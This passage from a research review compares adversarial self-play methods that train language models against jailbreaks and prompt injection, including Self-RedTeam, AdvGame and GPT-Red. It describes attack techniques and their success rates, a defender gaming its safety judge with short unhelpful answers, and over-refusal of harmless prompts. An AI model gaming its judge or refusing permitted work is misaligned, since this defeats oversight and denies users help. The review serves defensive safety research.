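| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | Self-RedTeam | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 67.5% | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| DAN, attack success | 54.0% | 21.3% | 5.0% |
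| HarmBench adversarial, attack success | 25.9% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| HarmBench plain, attack success | 16.3% | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| XSTest, benign compliance | 92.4% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7% | 22.0% | 25.7% |

Self-RedTeam's scores here differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from a separate comparison. Neither method was clearly better overall. Circuit breakers did better against DAN and HarmBench's disguised attacks and left conversational quality intact, while Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak and plain requests.

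Self-RedTeam's more practical advantage is that it moved from Llama to Qwen without any change to its settings. The authors argue that the two rival methods depend on details such as which layers of the network to alter. If so, those methods may have done poorly on Qwen partly because nobody retuned them for it.

### Learning safety or learning the judge

A model trained against a judge may learn to get good scores in ways that have little to do with safety. Self-play can't correct systematic errors in the judge, WildGuard, and a similar classifier used for testing could make the same errors.

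The drift penalty and auxiliary fine-tuning both counter this by keeping the model close to its earlier way of writing. AlpacaEval also uses a judge that favors different answers, and the full method still does well there on Qwen, but self-play alone does not. Its short, unhelpful answers look like a mild case of the problem. In their system, Paulus and colleagues have the judge compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, which they think may make the judge harder to game.

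Wen and colleagues scored the released Qwen models with a different judge, Alibaba's safety classifier Qwen3Guard, and still found the main gains. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, attack success fell from 70.1% to 44.2% for the 7B model and from 58.3% to 40.2% for the 14B model. On HarmBench's plain requests, it fell from 25.0% to 4.7% for the 7B model.

Wen and colleagues did not reproduce two of the original results for the 7B model. Liu and colleagues had reported that DAN's success fell from 39.0% to 22.2%, but Wen and colleagues found a fall of only 32.7% to 32.3%. XSTest compliance had risen slightly in the original paper, but in Wen and colleagues' results it fell from 94.0% to 90.4%. The change of judge and differences in how the two teams prompted the models could explain some of this. There is no such check for Llama, because Wen and colleagues copied its Self-RedTeam scores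 from the original paper.

WildJailbreak supplied both the seeds for training and the test on which self-play does best. Training used its plain requests and testing used its adversarial ones, but the two sets probably share many topics. This may help explain why self-play's advantage is steadier on WildJailbreak than on DAN or HarmBench. The GPT-4o tests on HarmBench are better evidence that the protection extends beyond WildJailbreak.

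All five models date from 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Newer commercial models have had the same weaknesses. In Wen and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 37.5% of the time, more often than against the trained Qwen 7B. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded less often against Gemini (35.0%) than against Qwen (66.9%). These comparisons don't show what self-play would add to a model that starts with Gemini's abilities and safety training.

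## Does the attacker need to learn, and should it share a model with the defender?

Self-play often made the defender safer than training on fixed prompts did, but the fixed-prompt runs had no attacker, so an untrained attacker that rewrote the prompts might have helped just as much. To argue that both sides should learn, Liu and colleagues compare the attacks the model writes in self-play with those it writes after attacker-only training, where the defender stays fixed.

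### How varied are the attacks?

The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning, as measured with SBERT, than those from attacker-only training. The attacker-only model kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the seeds were about something else. By the end of training, its attacks preserved the seed's intent only about 60% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then took about 250 attacks from late in each kind of training and had GPT-4o assign each one to a tactic on the WildTeaming project's list of 35. After attacker-only training, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context. Under self-play, the most common tactic was playing the request down with milder wording, which accounted for 29.8% of the attacks.

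They summarize the spread with an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution in bits. A model that used n tactics equally often would score n. Self-play scored 4.6 and attacker-only training 1.9. The scores are closer for harmless seeds alone, at about 4.9 and 3.3. Self-play's range is still fairly narrow, since five of the 35 tactics cover 99% of its attacks.

Most of the 17.8% difference in diversity seems to come from attacker-only training reducing variety, rather than from self-play adding it. On the abliterated Llama, the untrained attacker already scored 0.832 for diversity, and self-play raised this by only about 4%, to 0.866 (0.863 with auxiliary fine-tuning).

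The evidence that the attacks are new is weaker. Liu and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a model. The untrained model's perplexity was 24.74 on the self-play attacks and 8.62 on a comparison set. They describe that set as attacker-only attacks in the main text, but as the untrained model's own attacks in the appendix table and discussion. If the appendix is right, we should expect some increase, because a model usually has low perplexity on its own writing. Garbled text also has high perplexity. The count of tactics can't show that the attacks are new either, because GPT-4o had to choose from a list of known tactics.

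### The case for a single model

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using one model in both roles. First, a second model would double the memory needed or force the system to keep moving parameters on and off the chips. Second, they want the model to find and correct its own blind spots instead of adapting to an outside attacker's attack patterns. They did not train a version with two models, so the second reason is untested.

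Sharing a model can spread the defender's caution to the attacker. When Liu and colleagues sampled attacks from the second half of training, the attacker had refused to write 25.27% of them on the safety-trained Llama, compared with about 0.1% or less on the three Qwen models. They argue that Llama is unusually prone to refusing, and that the attacker matters only as a way to train the defender, which still improved.

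The abliterated Llama's attacker refused 7.21% of the time, which they take as a sign that training partly cures the problem. But this model began with almost no tendency to refuse, so its attacker probably learned to refuse during training, from its practice as a defender. These refusals may do little harm. Of the two checkpoints they compare, the one whose attacker had begun refusing was slightly safer on WildJailbreak, with an attack success rate of 26.2% compared with 33.2%, though that difference is within the normal variation between checkpoints.

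The opposite problem is that the trained model can still write attacks. Paulus and colleagues argue that such a model is necessarily unsafe as a defender, because the right instructions will get it to write attacks. They seem right if writing a jailbreak for somebody counts as harmful help, though a model that can write an attack may still refuse to answer one.

Liu and colleagues suggest three safeguards: a system prompt telling the model to refuse instructions that resemble the attacker's, a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs and outputs, and an agreement that users must accept before downloading the model. They concede that the system prompt won't stop a sophisticated attack. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out both the prompt and the classifier. If the attacker and defender are separate models, a developer can release only the defender.

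### AdvGame: two models with different goals

Paulus and colleagues at Meta built AdvGame with separate attacker and defender models. They worry that with shared parameters, training for one role interferes with the other and makes the attacks easier or less varied. Separating the models doesn't solve the refusal problem by itself, because the ordinary Llama also refused to write attacks for AdvGame. They instead used an abliterated copy, one modified to remove refusals, as the attacker, which isn't an option when a single model plays both roles.

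They also object to the zero-sum rewards. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. The objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. With both weights set to 1, a gibberish answer to a harmful prompt would probably count as harmless but not as a refusal, so the defender would get 0 instead of +2 and the attacker would gain. On a harmless prompt, though, gibberish would probably count as compliance and earn the defender the full +2.

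AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. It also differs from Self-RedTeam in rewarding the defender for answering harmful requests with "deflection", which means offering safe, related information. Its judge gives a flat refusal a low score.

A round of AdvGame goes as follows:

1. The attacker rewrites a seed in two ways, and a judge model checks that each version keeps the seed's intent.
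2. The defender writes two answers to each version that passes, and the judge compares them side by side and picks the better one.
3. The judge then compares the two winning answers to decide which version was the better attack.
4. Training makes each model more likely to write its winning text and less likely to write the losing one.

Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because they think judges compare two answers more reliably than they score one. The main version of AdvGame also generates training examples with a running average of each model's recent parameters, which smooths out sudden changes.

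They tested the released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen 7B against their own. GPT-4o judged the answers to the fixed lists of prompts.

| Qwen 7B | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench adversarial, attack success | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN, attack success | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR, attack success | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
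| GCG, attack success | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| WildJailbreak, benign compliance | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

Self-RedTeam still improves results on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but not on DAN, so the large DAN gain in the original paper looks doubtful for this model. AdvGame is much safer on every attack in the table except GCG, which uses strings of odd characters that neither system trains on.

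AdvGame was less clearly better on Llama. Attacks succeeded less often against its model than against Self-RedTeam's on HarmBench (7.4% vs. 14.9%) but more often on DAN (42.0% vs. 32.3%). Paulus and colleagues had to train this Self-RedTeam model themselves from the public code. It answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% in the original paper, so it may not represent the method fairly. AdvGame's Llama answered fewer still, 69.9%.

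### What explains AdvGame's lead?

The two systems differ in many ways besides whether the attacker and defender share a model. AdvGame's judge for Qwen has 32 billion parameters, while Self-RedTeam's has 7 billion. Each AdvGame run could use 16 H200 chips for up to 48 hours, or 768 chip-hours, compared with roughly 8 to 16 chip-hours for Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues also tuned their settings extensively and used some of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts to monitor training, which may have helped on that test. Some of the added safety also comes with more needless refusals (last row of the table).

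Their own experiments on Qwen 7B, which change one part of AdvGame at a time, are more informative. All figures are attack success rates.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench adversarial | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

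The Self-RedTeam paper doesn't compare a learning attacker with a frozen one that still rewrites prompts but doesn't get better at it. In that comparison, letting the attacker learn roughly halves the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and barely changes it on HarmBench. How the judge works and how the system generates examples both matter more.

None of these runs puts both roles into one model, so they can't show how much sharing a model hurts performance. But they suggest that using separate models doesn't alone explain AdvGame's lead. Without the running average, AdvGame still has two models, a larger judge and its own reward scheme, yet it does slightly worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and clearly worse on WildJailbreak.

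Paulus and colleagues also trained a version closer to Self-RedTeam, in which the judge gives numerical scores and a more conventional reinforcement learning algorithm updates the two models. PAIR succeeded against this version 15.0% of the time, far less often than against Self-RedTeam. But on HarmBench's plain harmful requests, this version gave harmful answers 8.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Self-RedTeam. It still had the larger judge and the non-zero-sum rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model either.

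### GPT-Red: many defenders

OpenAI has used a learning attacker on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (July 2026) describe an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against many defender models. The training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They name Self-RedTeam among the closest earlier work and also call their method self-play, although the attacker and defenders are separate models.

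GPT-Red trains mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. GPT-Red can try an attack on the defender and revise it based on the result before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

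In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that learned during training. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on tests the defender hadn't trained on. Together with AdvGame's result, this is good evidence that letting the attacker learn helps.

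They also tried attacker-only training and saw the same narrowing as Liu and colleagues, but give no figures. Even with a single learning defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks in early runs. Adding many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied. In one demonstration the attacker faced nine frozen defenders, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others. Variety may therefore depend more on having different opponents than on having one that learns. Self-RedTeam has only one defender, and its runs of 200 steps may be too short for this narrowing to appear.

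OpenAI then mixed attacks generated by GPT-Red into GPT-5.6's ordinary training, apparently without making GPT-5.6 a player in the game. It had done the same with earlier versions of GPT-Red for each production model since GPT-5.2. This approach worked well, even though it is closer to the alternating rounds that Liu and colleagues criticize than to their fully online method.

In one exercise, GPT-Red attacked several models in scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition that neither side had trained on. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, while human red-teamers found one in 13%. GPT-5.6 is less secure against the hardest attacks. OpenAI kept several sets of strong attacks out of its training, and the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of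 the attacks in each set.

These results are weak evidence about Self-RedTeam's task, refusing harmful requests, because GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks that try to get around such refusals. Wallace and colleagues expect later versions of GPT-Red to help train future GPT models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol under human red teaming, but it is unclear whether GPT-Red contributed.

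### Other systems with two roles

Microsoft's AdvGRPO also has a separate attacker and defender, so the attacker can be the larger model, which isn't possible when the two share a model. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter defender against attackers of different sizes. Attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 21.2% of the time after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker and 31.7% after training against a seven-billion-parameter one. The larger attacker also made the defender refuse more harmless prompts.

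Like GPT-Red's early versions, AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though its defender was learning. Training normally switched between the attacker and the defender every ten steps. When Bullwinkel and colleagues switched after every step, the defender was no safer, so updating both sides at nearly the same time may matter less than Liu and colleagues suggest.

Safety Self-Play, the method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also uses one model as both attacker and defender. It adds a memory of past exchanges, and the model practices again mostly on those it handled badly. This could help it defend against attacks that the current attacker has stopped using. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that the method clearly outperformed training on fixed sets of attacks. They also claim to be the first to apply self-play to language model safety,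 but Self-RedTeam appeared about seven months earlier.

WaltzRL, the method in *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), trains two models together to cooperate rather than compete. One model answers the user, and the other gives feedback that the first can use to improve its answer. Training used 10,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 borderline prompts that models tend to refuse without good reason. Both sets were fixed, so WaltzRL has no attacker that learns.
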